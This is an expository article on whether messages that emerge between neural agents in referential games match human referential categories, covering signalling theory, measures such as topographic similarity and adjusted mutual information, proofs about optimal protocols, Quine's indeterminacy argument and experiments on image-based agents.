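# Whether Emergent Agent Communication Can Align with Human Referential Categories

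## Referential games and what it means for a message to refer

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents, usually neural networks, develop signals that nobody programmed into them. Researchers give agents with no vocabulary a channel for sending symbols and a task that requires them to share information, then let them practise. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications from the field, and the most common task among them was the referential game. In this game, one agent, the sender, sees a target object and sends a message. Another agent, the receiver, must use the message to identify the target.

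By the end of training, the sender consistently gives some inputs one message and other inputs another. This mapping from inputs to messages is the emergent protocol, and it partitions the inputs into groups that share a message. Human speakers also group things by word, as when English speakers call both ripe tomatoes and fire engines "red". The set of things that speakers pick out with one word or phrase is a human referential category. Do the agents' groups match these categories, and if not, can people still work out what a message means? People who work with or oversee these agents need to understand the messages, even when the agents win their games, because otherwise they cannot check what one agent has passed to another.

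### From lanterns to neural networks

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how people can share a convention without having met to agree on it. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The relevant part is a small model of signalling, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) lay out in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sender perceives the state of the world but can only produce a sign. The receiver perceives only the sign, and then acts. Both get a payoff that depends on how well the act suits the state. The sender follows a rule from states to signs, the receiver follows a rule from signs to acts, and together the two rules map states to acts.

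Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of the Old North Church hangs one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea, and Revere prepares accordingly. Neither man can improve the outcome by changing his own rule alone, so the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium. The code is a convention because the opposite code would have worked equally well. Some equilibria convey no information. If the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees, Revere's best reply is an all-purpose defence, and neither man gains by changing his rule alone. Between these extremes, the sender may pool some states by giving them the same sign.

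Lewis assumed that agents are rational and know a good deal about each other. Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions in 1996 and showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain, trial-and-error learning by individuals can also stabilise it, and this makes the model applicable to neural networks.

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) describe an early neural version of the game in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*. They showed two images to both agents and told only the sender which one was the target. The sender chose one symbol from a fixed list of meaningless index numbers. The receiver saw the symbol and the two images and pointed at one of them, and both agents earned a point if it was the target. The agents needed about 500 training updates, or 16,000 examples, before they communicated effectively. Other experimenters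 show the sender the target alone, add more distractors (candidates that are not the target), or show the receiver a similar picture instead of the original.

The channel is usually discrete, meaning that each message is one symbol or a string of symbols from a finite vocabulary. This makes messages resemble words, but it complicates training because backpropagation, the usual way of passing small corrections back through a network, doesn't work across a discrete choice. REINFORCE, which Lazaridou and colleagues used, samples a choice and then makes that choice more probable in proportion to the reward that follows. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the discrete choice during training with a noisy blend of symbols that is close to a single symbol, so the receiver's errors can be used to correct the sender directly. Both methods train the agents to do whatever helps the receiver answer correctly, and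 neither uses human words.

The type of game determines what counts as a correct answer. In a discrimination game, the receiver picks the target out of a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, it has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message alone; Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, classes this as a "generative" game. Peters and colleagues note that early papers often used the names interchangeably. But a discrimination message only has to distinguish the target from the other candidates, while a reconstruction message has to narrow down the target itself. This difference provably affects which inputs end up sharing a message.

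### Eight objects and two messages

A world of eight objects illustrates the problem, with one object for each combination of two colours, two shapes and two brightness levels. The sender has two messages, A and B. Suppose that after training it sends A for bright objects and B for dark ones, while an English speaker allowed only one word says "red" or "blue".

| Object | Agents' message | Human word |
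|---|---|---|
| bright red circle | A | red |
| bright red square | A | red |
| bright blue circle | A | blue |
| bright blue square | A | blue |
| dark red circle | B | red |
| dark red square | B | red |
| dark blue circle | B | blue |
| dark blue square | B | blue |

Information theory counts in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If all eight objects are equally likely, it takes three bits to identify one. After message A only four remain, which takes two bits, so the message carried one. Write $H$ for uncertainty (entropy) and $I$ for the reduction in it that the message brings (mutual information), with $M$ the message, $O$ the object and $C$ the colour word:

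$$I(M;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid M) = 3 - 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

$$I(M;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid M) = 1 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}$$

The second line is zero because two of the four bright objects are red and two are blue, and the same holds for the dark ones. A listener who hears A therefore learns nothing about colour, the one property that the human word conveys, even though the message is as informative about the object as a single binary signal can be.

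The reward would not push the agents towards colour, the human division, over brightness. Suppose a discrimination game has one distractor, drawn at random from the other seven objects, and the agents signal brightness. Four of the seven differ from the target in brightness, so the receiver always picks correctly when one of them is the distractor. When the distractor is one of the three that share the target's brightness, the receiver guesses between the two objects. The success rate is $4/7 + 3/7 \times 1/2 = 11/14$, about 79 per cent, and a pair of agents that signalled colour would have the same rate. In a reconstruction game, either pair would rebuild the exact object one time in four.

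The lantern code had two states and two signs, so the only open question was which sign went with which state. With eight objects and two messages, the sender must pool several objects under the same message, so which objects go together is also an open question. Human speakers settled both questions long ago, for reasons that may not apply to the agents.

### Three senses of alignment

A claim that a protocol aligns with human categories can mean that a human and an agent succeed together in the game. It can also mean that the agent's messages and the human's words partition the world in the same way, or that a message and a word give the receiver the same belief, meaning the same probability distribution over world states.

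Joint success is the easiest of these to measure, but it does not imply a shared partition. Suppose the sender uses A for bright objects and B for dark ones, while a human receiver takes A to mean "red" and B to mean "blue". If every round pairs a bright red object with a dark blue one, the human always wins, because brightness and colour coincide. If a bright blue target is paired with a dark red distractor, the sender emits A, the human points at the red object, and the human loses every such round. Over randomly drawn pairs, the human would be right half the time, which is chance. With practice, a human could learn that A means "bright" and do as well as the trained receiver. That success would be real, but it would come from the human learning the agents' category, and the words "red" and "blue" would still divide the objects differently.

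Trained agents have developed a stranger code than one based on brightness. When Lazaridou and colleagues cut the vocabulary to two symbols, the agents still came close to solving the task. The sender's weights suggested that it chose a symbol by comparing the two images' vectors, for instance by whether one number in the target's vector was higher or lower than the same number in the other's. The researchers then checked whether the symbols were used consistently. If "red" picks out X beside Y, it should not later pick out Z beside X, since X is red too. With two symbols, both symbols violated this rule on all three datasets; with a vocabulary of 100, at most 5 per cent of the symbols in use did. The researchers note that relative terms in human language also violate it. "The smiling one" can mean the Mona Lisa when the face beside her is frowning, but the other face when it has a broad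 grin. Whether an image gets such a symbol depends on the image beside it, so there is no fixed group of images to compare with a human category.

Success can also hide a mismatch between the two agents' categories. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes two robots that name coloured toy monsters. The speaker records a green monster as the colour value (7, 246, 9), invents a category around it and coins the word "fusemo". The hearer, whose camera gives (5, 243, 2) for the same monster, attaches the word to a category of its own. The robots share the scene and the word, but neither has access to the other's category. If the hearer later points at the right monster, the two categories agree about this scene, but their boundaries may still differ. The agents adjust their stored colour values after each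 successful game so that the categories converge over many rounds.

A receiver's belief after a message depends on what it expected beforehand, which a partition leaves out. If the receiver knows the code and considers all eight objects equally likely, then after A it assigns probability 1/4 to each bright object. After "red", a human hearer with the same expectations assigns 1/4 to each red object. The two beliefs overlap only on the two bright red objects, which together hold half the probability in each. But if both already know that the room contains only bright red and dark blue things, A and "red" leave them with identical beliefs, even though the partitions of the full world differ. Conversely, two hearers who divide the objects in the same way will end with different beliefs if one of them expects mostly circles.

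### Two common measures

Researchers seldom have a human on hand for every trained pair, so they compute scores from the messages. Topographic similarity measures whether similar inputs get similar messages. Brighton and Kirby proposed it in 2006 for the study of language evolution, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural agents. For inputs $s_i$ and their messages $m_i$, with a distance function $\delta$ for each space, it is

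$$\text{topsim} = \rho\Big(\{\delta_S(s_i, s_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta_M(m_i, m_j)\}_{i<j}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two lists. The distance between messages is usually the number of edits that turn one into the other. The construction mirrors representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, as *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) observes.

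The eight objects form 28 pairs. If the distance between two objects is the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are not, the brightness and colour protocols both have a topographic similarity of about 0.47. The formula doesn't use human words, and because it counts all three attributes equally, the score cannot show which attribute the messages follow.

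It is also unclear what a high topographic similarity score predicts. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and accuracy on new inputs. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found no such link in discrimination games with images, using either of two measures of distance between images. The measure may work better when the inputs are lists of attributes, but even then it can mislead. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) trained agents on synthetic objects with 50 attribute values. One protocol reached an accuracy of 0.86 with a topographic similarity of 0.45, and another reached an accuracy of 0.92 with a topographic similarity of 0.07.

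Adjusted mutual information (AMI) brings the human labels in. It takes the mutual information between messages $M$ and labels $L$ and corrects it for the overlap that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(M;L) - \bar{I}}{H_{\max} - \bar{I}}$$

Here $\bar{I}$ is the average mutual information over random reassignments of the labels, and $H_{\max}$ is the entropy of the messages or of the labels, whichever is larger. There are 70 ways to assign four "red" labels to eight objects. Two of them match the bright–dark split perfectly and give 1 bit, 32 put three red labels on one side and one on the other and give 0.19 bits, and 36 put two on each side and give 0 bits, so the average is 0.115 bits. The AMI between the brightness protocol and the colour words is therefore $(0 - 0.115)/(1 - 0.115)$, or about −0.13, which is slightly worse than chance. Between the same protocol and the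 labels "bright" and "dark", it is 1. AMI thus distinguishes two protocols that have the same topographic similarity and game score.

AMI can compare messages only with the labels that somebody supplies. An analyst who had only colour words would learn that the messages do not follow colour, but would learn nothing about brightness. AMI also cannot show which message goes with which word. It is 1 for a colour protocol whether A stands for red or for blue, and a human who guessed the wrong way round would lose every round in which the colours differed.

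Low AMI values also need careful interpretation. Carmeli and colleagues deliberately gave one pair of agents a very wide channel, and the pair reached an accuracy of 0.991 with an AMI of 0.000. The sender produced 1,000 different messages, built from 3,899 different words, in a game with 17 human concepts. When every test item gets its own message, each message determines its item's label, but the same would be true if the labels were shuffled, so AMI's correction for chance reduces the score to zero. An AMI of zero can therefore occur because the messages carry no information about the human category, or because no message repeats in the sample.

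## Why winning the game leaves the referent open

In the eight-object world, agents that signal brightness and agents that signal colour win equally often. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that explains this tie and also covers much stranger protocols. In the standard discrimination game, the score a protocol can earn depends only on how often the sender uses each message, not on what the inputs behind a message have in common. In the paper's version of the reconstruction game, what those inputs have in common does affect the score, though not always enough to favour a human category.

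### Semantic consistency

Ben Zion and colleagues argue that a message shared by several inputs is meaningful only if those inputs resemble one another, and they call a protocol semantically consistent if this holds on average. A protocol meets this definition if an input drawn at random is closer, in average squared distance, to a second input drawn from those that share its message than to one drawn from the whole set.

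The same condition can be written with variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of inputs from their mean. Let $X$ be a random input and $p(m)$ the probability that the sender uses message $m$. The protocol is semantically consistent if

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid m) < \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The left side is the variance that remains, on average, once the message is known.

To apply this to the eight objects, we can describe each one with three numbers: colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), shape (0 for circle, 1 for square) and brightness (0 for dark, 1 for bright). Each number is 0 for half the objects and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 0.25 and the total variance is 0.75. Within each group of the colour protocol, colour doesn't vary, so the total variance is only 0.5. It is also 0.5 within each group of the brightness protocol, so both protocols are semantically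 consistent.

In a protocol based on parity, the sender adds up the three numbers and sends A if the sum is odd and B if it is even. Message A then covers the bright red circle, the bright blue square, the dark red square and the dark blue circle. Half of these objects are red, half are circles and half are bright, and the same is true of the objects B covers. The message therefore removes none of the 0.75 variance, and the protocol fails the test.

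The test is easy to pass, however. Of the 70 ways to assign A to four objects and B to the other four, 62 are semantically consistent, because most arbitrary splits put slightly more of one colour, shape or brightness on one side. The average split leaves a variance of about 0.64. A protocol that passes may therefore be no better than a random one, so a useful experiment has to compare it with random protocols.

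### Why the discrimination game ignores similarity

Suppose the receiver knows the sender's protocol perfectly. It can discard every candidate that would have received a different message, but it has to guess among the rest. If $k$ distractors share the target's message, the receiver gives the target a probability of $1/(1+k)$. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or $\log(1+k)$. Each independently drawn distractor shares the message $m$ with probability $p(m)$, so with $d$ candidates the average loss is

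$$\sum_m p(m)\;\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1 + \mathrm{Binomial}(d-1,\,p(m))\big)$$

where the binomial term is the random number of distractors that share the message. With a single distractor, this reduces to $\sum_m p(m)^2$, multiplied by a constant.

The formula for the loss depends on the inputs only through the probabilities of the messages. Ben Zion and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when the sender uses all its messages equally often. Any sender that does so can be part of an optimal sender-receiver pair, even if its mapping from inputs to messages was chosen at random.

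With one distractor, the receiver loses only when the target and distractor share a message and it guesses wrong, so it wins with probability $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m p(m)^2$. The colour, brightness and parity protocols all use each message half the time, so they all win 75 per cent of games. (The earlier figure was 79 per cent because the distractor always differed from the target.) A sender that used A for one object and B for the other seven would win only 61 per cent. The game therefore favours protocols that divide the objects evenly, but all 70 of these win equally often, and only two of them follow colour.

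In one example from the proof, the messages explain less of the variance in the inputs than a random assignment would. The inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6, without zero, and there are six messages. The sender gives each number the same message as its negative, so every group has a mean of zero and the messages explain none of the variance. Yet the protocol is optimal, because the sender uses all six messages equally often. The receiver can choose correctly because it sees the candidates. If the message means "6 or −6" and the candidates are −6 and 2, it picks −6.

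These results assume that the receiver can compute any function of the message and the candidates, and that the distractors are independent draws from the same distribution as the target. Calling a protocol inconsistent also assumes that Euclidean distance between inputs tracks similarity of meaning. This is doubtful for raw pixels, because an image of a digit shifted slightly to one side can be far from the original. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest using the internal vectors of a trained network in such cases.

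### What reconstruction adds

In the reconstruction game that Ben Zion and colleagues analyse, the receiver outputs a point in the input space, and the loss is the squared distance between it and the target. The receiver's best answer to a message is the mean of all the inputs that received it. The average loss then equals the left side of the consistency condition, so the agents do best by minimising the variance within each group of inputs that share a message. Every optimal protocol is therefore semantically consistent, provided that the sender can produce at least one consistent protocol and the receiver is again unrestricted.

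This is also the objective of k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into a fixed number of compact groups. The k-means algorithm repeats two steps, which here amount to optimizing each agent in turn while the other stays fixed. The sender gives each input the message whose reconstruction is closest to it, and the receiver then moves each reconstruction to the mean of its group.

For the eight objects, a receiver that hears "red" in the colour protocol answers with (0, 0.5, 0.5), a red thing halfway between circle and square and halfway between dark and bright. Its average loss is 0.5. Under the parity protocol, the receiver answers both messages with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same answer it would give without a message, and its average loss is 0.75. The lowest average loss possible with two messages is 0.5, and only the colour, shape and brightness protocols reach it. This leaves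 six of the 70 even protocols, or three if it doesn't matter which group gets A.

Rebuilding the target excludes the parity protocol only because the score depends on the distance between the rebuilt object and the target. If the agents earned a point only for naming the exact object, the parity protocol would succeed one time in four, just like the colour protocol. Ben Zion and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a receiver that assigns a probability to every possible input and is scored on the probability it gave the right one. In that game, the optimal protocols maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages. All three protocols carry one bit about the object, so this version of the game cannot exclude parity.

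Nothing so far favours colour over brightness, but this tie depends on the units used to record each feature. If the agents' camera records dark as 0 and bright as 2, the variance of brightness rises from 0.25 to 1, and the total variance rises to 1.5. The colour protocol now leaves 1.25 of that total, while the brightness protocol still leaves 0.5 and becomes the best. The objects are the same, and English speakers have not changed how they use "red".

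The colour and brightness protocols would both still be semantically consistent in those units, even though the brightness protocol carries no information about colour. So consistency is not sufficient for human-like reference, though it is necessary, at least where the distance measure reflects the similarities that people care about.

### Shapes and handwritten digits

Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of images. Each picture in Shapes shows a single object in one of eight shapes and one of seven colours, with random position, rotation, size and distortion. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, so there were 10,000 possible messages. The discrimination agents trained with 40 distractors.

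All agents then took the same test with 41 candidates, where guessing succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. For the reconstruction agents, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction as the receiver's choice. They also measured the variance among images that shared a message and compared it with a baseline that kept the group sizes but shuffled the images between groups.

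| Images and game | Messages used | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Variance, trained | Variance, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 0.34 | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 0.09 | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 0.37 | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 0.36 | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| MNIST, supervised discrimination | 287 | 87% | 0.27 | 1,382 | 1,822 |

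On Shapes, the discrimination agents chose correctly about twice as often as the reconstruction agents, but their messages grouped images much less tightly. Variance within the groups was 18 per cent below the shuffled baseline for discrimination and 48 per cent below it for reconstruction. On MNIST, the reductions were 31 per cent for discrimination and 64 per cent for reconstruction. Topographic similarity differed clearly between the two games on Shapes but was nearly identical on MNIST, despite the large difference in variance there.

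The researchers also checked the messages against human labels. They defined a message's purity as the share of its images that carry its most common label. On MNIST, the reconstruction messages were almost perfectly pure by digit, although the agents never saw a label, and the discrimination messages were much less pure. The reconstruction score was high partly because the agents spread 5,440 images over about 2,500 messages, and groups of roughly two images are more likely to share a label than larger ones. On Shapes, where the researchers scored each message on its purest attribute, the gap was small, with 57 per cent for reconstruction and 50 per cent for discrimination.

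The supervised game in the last row uses the digit labels to choose distractors, so the receiver never has to tell two sevens apart. With one distractor and equally common labels $y$, the optimal sender minimises

$$\sum_m p(m)^2 - \sum_m\sum_y p(m,y)^2$$

The first term is the loss of the ordinary game. The second rewards the sender for keeping each message to a single label. If the eight objects carry colour labels and the distractor always has the other colour, the colour protocol wins every game, while the brightness and parity protocols still win only 75 per cent. On MNIST, this game raised purity further above the shuffled baseline than the other games did. The reward here does favour a human category, but only because a human supplied it when choosing the distractors. The variance among images given the same message was only 24 per cent below the baseline, because the sender gains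 nothing by giving thin and thick sevens different messages.

One result contradicts the theory. The discrimination loss is lowest when the sender spreads its inputs over as many messages as possible, so the discrimination agents should have used more messages than the reconstruction agents. They used fewer on both datasets, and on MNIST they used only 402 of the 10,000 available. These networks therefore did not learn any of the optimal protocols that the proofs describe. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

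### Quine's rabbit

Quine (1960) illustrates a version of this problem in *Word and Object* with an imagined linguist who is trying to translate a language unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" on many occasions, finds that speakers agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is, and writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief stage of a rabbit's life, and there are parts still attached to a rabbit. A speaker whose word applied to the stages or the parts would agree and disagree on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

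The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear and then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would not establish that the word applies to whole rabbits, because the question presupposes a translation of "is the same as", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", then "yes" fits the attached parts equally well. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection that such tests can rule out alternative translations, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a sufficiently odd translation can always fit the new evidence.

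Quine argues that a linguist who translates a word as "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits but not for their stages or parts. He concludes that more data would not settle which of these the word refers to, because there is no fact about which it is.

The uncertainty about the eight objects is milder than Quine's problem in one respect, because testing can resolve it. A person who wonders whether A means "bright" or "red" can show the sender a dark red circle and see which message comes back. Showing the sender all eight objects would reveal the whole partition. Quine's problem would remain, since A could apply to bright objects, to their surfaces or to the moments during which they are bright, and the receiver would point at the same things in each case. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict which object the receiver will choose.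 But no one can show a sender every possible photograph, and any limited sample is compatible with many partitions of the rest.

David Lewis, whose signalling model underlies the referential game, replied in the 1980s to Hilary Putnam, who had extended Quine's argument to the terms of any theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that among the interpretations that fit a speaker's usage, the correct one assigns the most natural referents. Consider "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards. Until that date, nothing in a speaker's behaviour shows whether "green" means green or grue. Lewis would say that it means green, because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. On the same grounds, "gavagai" would refer to rabbits rather than to attached rabbit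 parts.

If Lewis is right, the parity protocol is a poor candidate for reference, since the objects that share a message are no more alike than grue things. But his reply doesn't help us choose between colour and brightness, both ordinary properties. It also depends on a ranking of properties that Lewis took to be a basic fact about the world. People may share enough of that ranking to understand one another, but whether a neural network shares it depends on how the network learns.

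### Whether learning narrows the choice

This suggests an objection to the argument from optimal protocols. Real networks start from particular weights and have an architecture that makes some distinctions easier than others. Rather than picking at random from the 70 protocols, they might reliably find sensible ones, even if absurd ones can also earn the full reward.

*Emergent Communication* shows where such preferences can enter. When a receiver assigns probabilities to the possible inputs, the agents' loss splits into two parts:

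$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)$$

The first, the information term, is the uncertainty about the input that remains after the message. The second is the co-adaptation term, in which $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the gap between $\rho$, the receiver's actual belief after a message, and $\rho^*$, the belief that would be correct given how the sender uses the message. A similar split holds for discrimination games. The proofs about optimal protocols with unrestricted receivers assume that the gap between $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ is zero. During training it isn't, and the sender does better if it chooses messages that the receiver already interprets with some accuracy.

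For the eight objects, the information term is 2 bits under the colour, brightness and parity protocols. Suppose that, by chance, the receiver's initial weights make it assign probability 3/4 to the object being bright after A and to its being dark after B. The co-adaptation term is then 0.42 bits for a sender that signals brightness and 1.21 bits for one that signals colour. Training therefore pushes the sender towards signalling brightness, although colour would have worked just as well if the receiver's initial weights had favoured it.

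The receiver's architecture can have a more lasting effect. In the main experiments of *Emergent Communication*, the receiver predicted each attribute separately and multiplied the probabilities, so it couldn't represent the parity protocol. After either message, it would assign equal probability to both colours, both shapes and both brightness levels, and so 1/8 to each object instead of 1/4 to each of the right four. The co-adaptation term could never fall below 1 bit under parity, whereas it can reach zero under a colour or brightness protocol. The architecture excludes parity without a distance measure, but it too fails to favour either colour or brightness.

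The experiments confirm that how the agents are trained matters. The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and the agents were trained on 4,000 of the million combinations. The sender soon developed messages that were unambiguous even for unseen objects, but the receiver overfitted. The co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects while it grew on new ones. The researchers then restarted the receiver after every update to the sender and trained it only until it stopped improving on held-out objects. To judge the resulting messages, they trained a fresh receiver on them and tested it on unseen objects. Its average accuracy per attribute was 0.95, compared with 0.58 under ordinary training, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. The task and channel were the same, so the difference came from how the receiver learned.

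The Shapes and MNIST results also support the objection up to a point. If discrimination agents chose arbitrarily, the variance within their groups would match the shuffled baseline, but it was clearly lower. However, both games used an image encoder that Ben Zion and colleagues had first trained to reconstruct images and then frozen. The sender therefore received images that this encoder had already arranged for reconstruction, and the researchers measured variance in the same encoder's space. The preference for similar images may have come from the encoder rather than the discrimination game.

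Limiting the receiver does not guarantee a consistent protocol either. The discrimination result still holds if the receiver has to score each candidate separately, without seeing the others. It also holds in at least one game where Ben Zion and colleagues limit how fast the receiver's output can change; their example pairs each number with its negative. They think a receiver that compares candidates and messages as vectors, as most do in practice, might favour consistent protocols if its image encoder is also limited, but they have not proved this.

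The objection is right that learning narrows the choice and makes something as contrived as parity unlikely in many networks, but the remaining protocols need not use human categories. The protocols a network tends to learn depend on its inputs, architecture and training history, none of which need favour the properties that people name. Agents trained on a discrimination game have even communicated successfully about images of random noise, which contain no objects to name.

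## What trained agents were found to respond to

The proofs about optimal protocols show what agents could do and still win. To find out what trained agents do, researchers have to examine their internal representations or change their inputs. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, concluded that their agents' symbols captured general properties of objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the games, examined the agents' internal vectors and concluded that the symbols did not capture such properties.

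### Symbols that seemed to follow concepts

Lazaridou and colleagues took 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, from a list that sorts them into 20 broader categories. They sampled 100 photographs of each concept from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In the same-image game, both agents saw the same two photographs, which showed different concepts, and the sender sent a single symbol to indicate the target.

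The agents received each photograph as a vector of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers rather than as pixels. The vectors came from VGG, a network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs by object, so similar objects tended to have similar vectors before the agents exchanged any symbols.

The researchers tried two kinds of sender. The "agnostic" sender was a generic network, while the "informed" sender had a design that encouraged it to compare the two vectors number by number. Both won at least 99 per cent of their games. With 100 symbols available, the informed sender used 38 or 58, depending on which VGG vectors it received, while the agnostic sender never used more than two.

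To see what the symbols corresponded to, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then measured purity, the share of concepts that belonged to the most common category in their group. Purity was 32 to 46 per cent for the informed sender, 17 to 27 percentage points above chance. For the agnostic sender, it was about 20 per cent, or 15 points above chance. The agnostic sender used two symbols, which seemed to divide living from non-living things.

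Agents could have achieved this by agreeing on details of particular photographs. In the different-image game, the researchers therefore gave the agents different photographs of the same two concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The informed sender still won every game. Its purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent with 100 symbols available and from 32 to 37 per cent with ten, which the researchers took as a sign that the symbols had more general meanings.

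When the details of the photographs were hidden, the informed sender's margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points with 100 symbols but rose from 17 to 19 with ten. The agnostic sender's margin fell in both cases. These margins give little reason to think that hiding the details made the symbols more like concepts.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to make the code readable by people. They trained a sender that spent half its time on the game and half on naming photographs with 100 human labels, using the same internal representation of the images for both. The agents still won practically every game, and purity rose to 70 per cent, 37 points above chance. When the target had one of the 100 labels, the sender produced the matching symbol 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance, so the agents won many games with a symbol that did not match the target's label.

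To test people, the researchers repeated this training with images from another dataset, whose images mostly showed nothing on the label list. People saw 298 pairs of images, each with the sender's word, and chose the image that seemed more closely related to the word. They picked the target 68 per cent of the time, on pairs that the trained receiver had always got right. Some of the words led people to the target by association, without naming what was in it. All ten people who saw "dolphin" chose a stretch of sea, and eight out of ten who saw "fence" chose a patch of land.

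### How the agents represented the images

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both games with the informed sender and trained 100 pairs of agents on each, changing only the random seed. They expected the agents to preserve the similarities among VGG's vectors, since this would have been a simple way to tell concepts apart.

They tested this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which can compare two systems even if their vectors have different lengths. Like topographic similarity, it is a rank correlation between two lists of pairwise comparisons, but here each list holds the similarities within one system. If $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ are the vectors that two systems assign to image $x$, then

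$$\text{RSA}(r_1,r_2)=\rho\Big(\{\cos(r_1(x_i),r_1(x_j))\}_{i<j},\ \{\cos(r_2(x_i),r_2(x_j))\}_{i<j}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is again the Spearman correlation and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. A score of 1 means that both systems rank all the pairs in the same order.

Two agents can score perfectly with each other even when neither matches the input well. Take the eight objects, with each described by its colour, shape and brightness, and with distances used instead of cosines. If both agents' internal vectors keep only brightness, the agents rank all 28 pairs identically, so they score 1 with each other, but each scores only 0.47 with the input. Agents that kept only colour would get the same scores, so this score, like topographic similarity, cannot distinguish the two cases. Agents that kept only parity would score 1 with each other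 and −0.47 with the input.

Agents can agree perfectly with each other no matter what they respond to. A low score for agreement with the input is also ambiguous, because the agents may have dropped details that the human category ignores.

Bouchacourt and Baroni computed the scores on 4,610 held-out photographs. They counted a training run as successful if the agents won at least 80 per cent of their validation games.

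| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender–receiver | Sender–input | Receiver–input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the successful agents' image representations matched each other almost perfectly but matched the input only weakly. The representations of the few agents that failed had stayed closer to the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni inferred that agents seem to have to drift away from the input to communicate.

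The different-image game doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the failed runs ended slightly further from the input than the successful ones. Only 19 of the 100 runs succeeded, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues had reported perfect scores with the same kind of sender. Bouchacourt and Baroni do not explain the difference.

Photographs of the same concept became less similar to each other inside the sender, which counts against one harmless explanation for the drift. The two photographs in a game always showed different concepts, so the agents never had to tell one dog from another and might have come to treat all dogs alike. That would have made photographs of the same concept more similar. In VGG's vectors, two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the sender, the figure was 0.57 after the same-image game and 1.07 after the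 different-image game. For broader classes such as mammals and furniture, it fell from 0.61 to 0.30 in the same-image game but rose to 0.75 in the different-image game. All these values are above zero, so the agents had weakened the grouping by concept without erasing it.

The pairs whose similarity changed most look much stranger. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender and 0.95 in the receiver.

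### Random noise and swapped targets

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two inputs. If so, the agents should succeed even when the inputs didn't represent objects. The researchers therefore replaced the image vectors with vectors of random numbers and tested the best pair of agents from each game, without further training. A pair that guessed would win 50 per cent of the time.

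| Agents trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents from the same-image game did better with random numbers than when the sender and receiver saw different real photographs of familiar concepts. Seeing exactly the same input helped them most.

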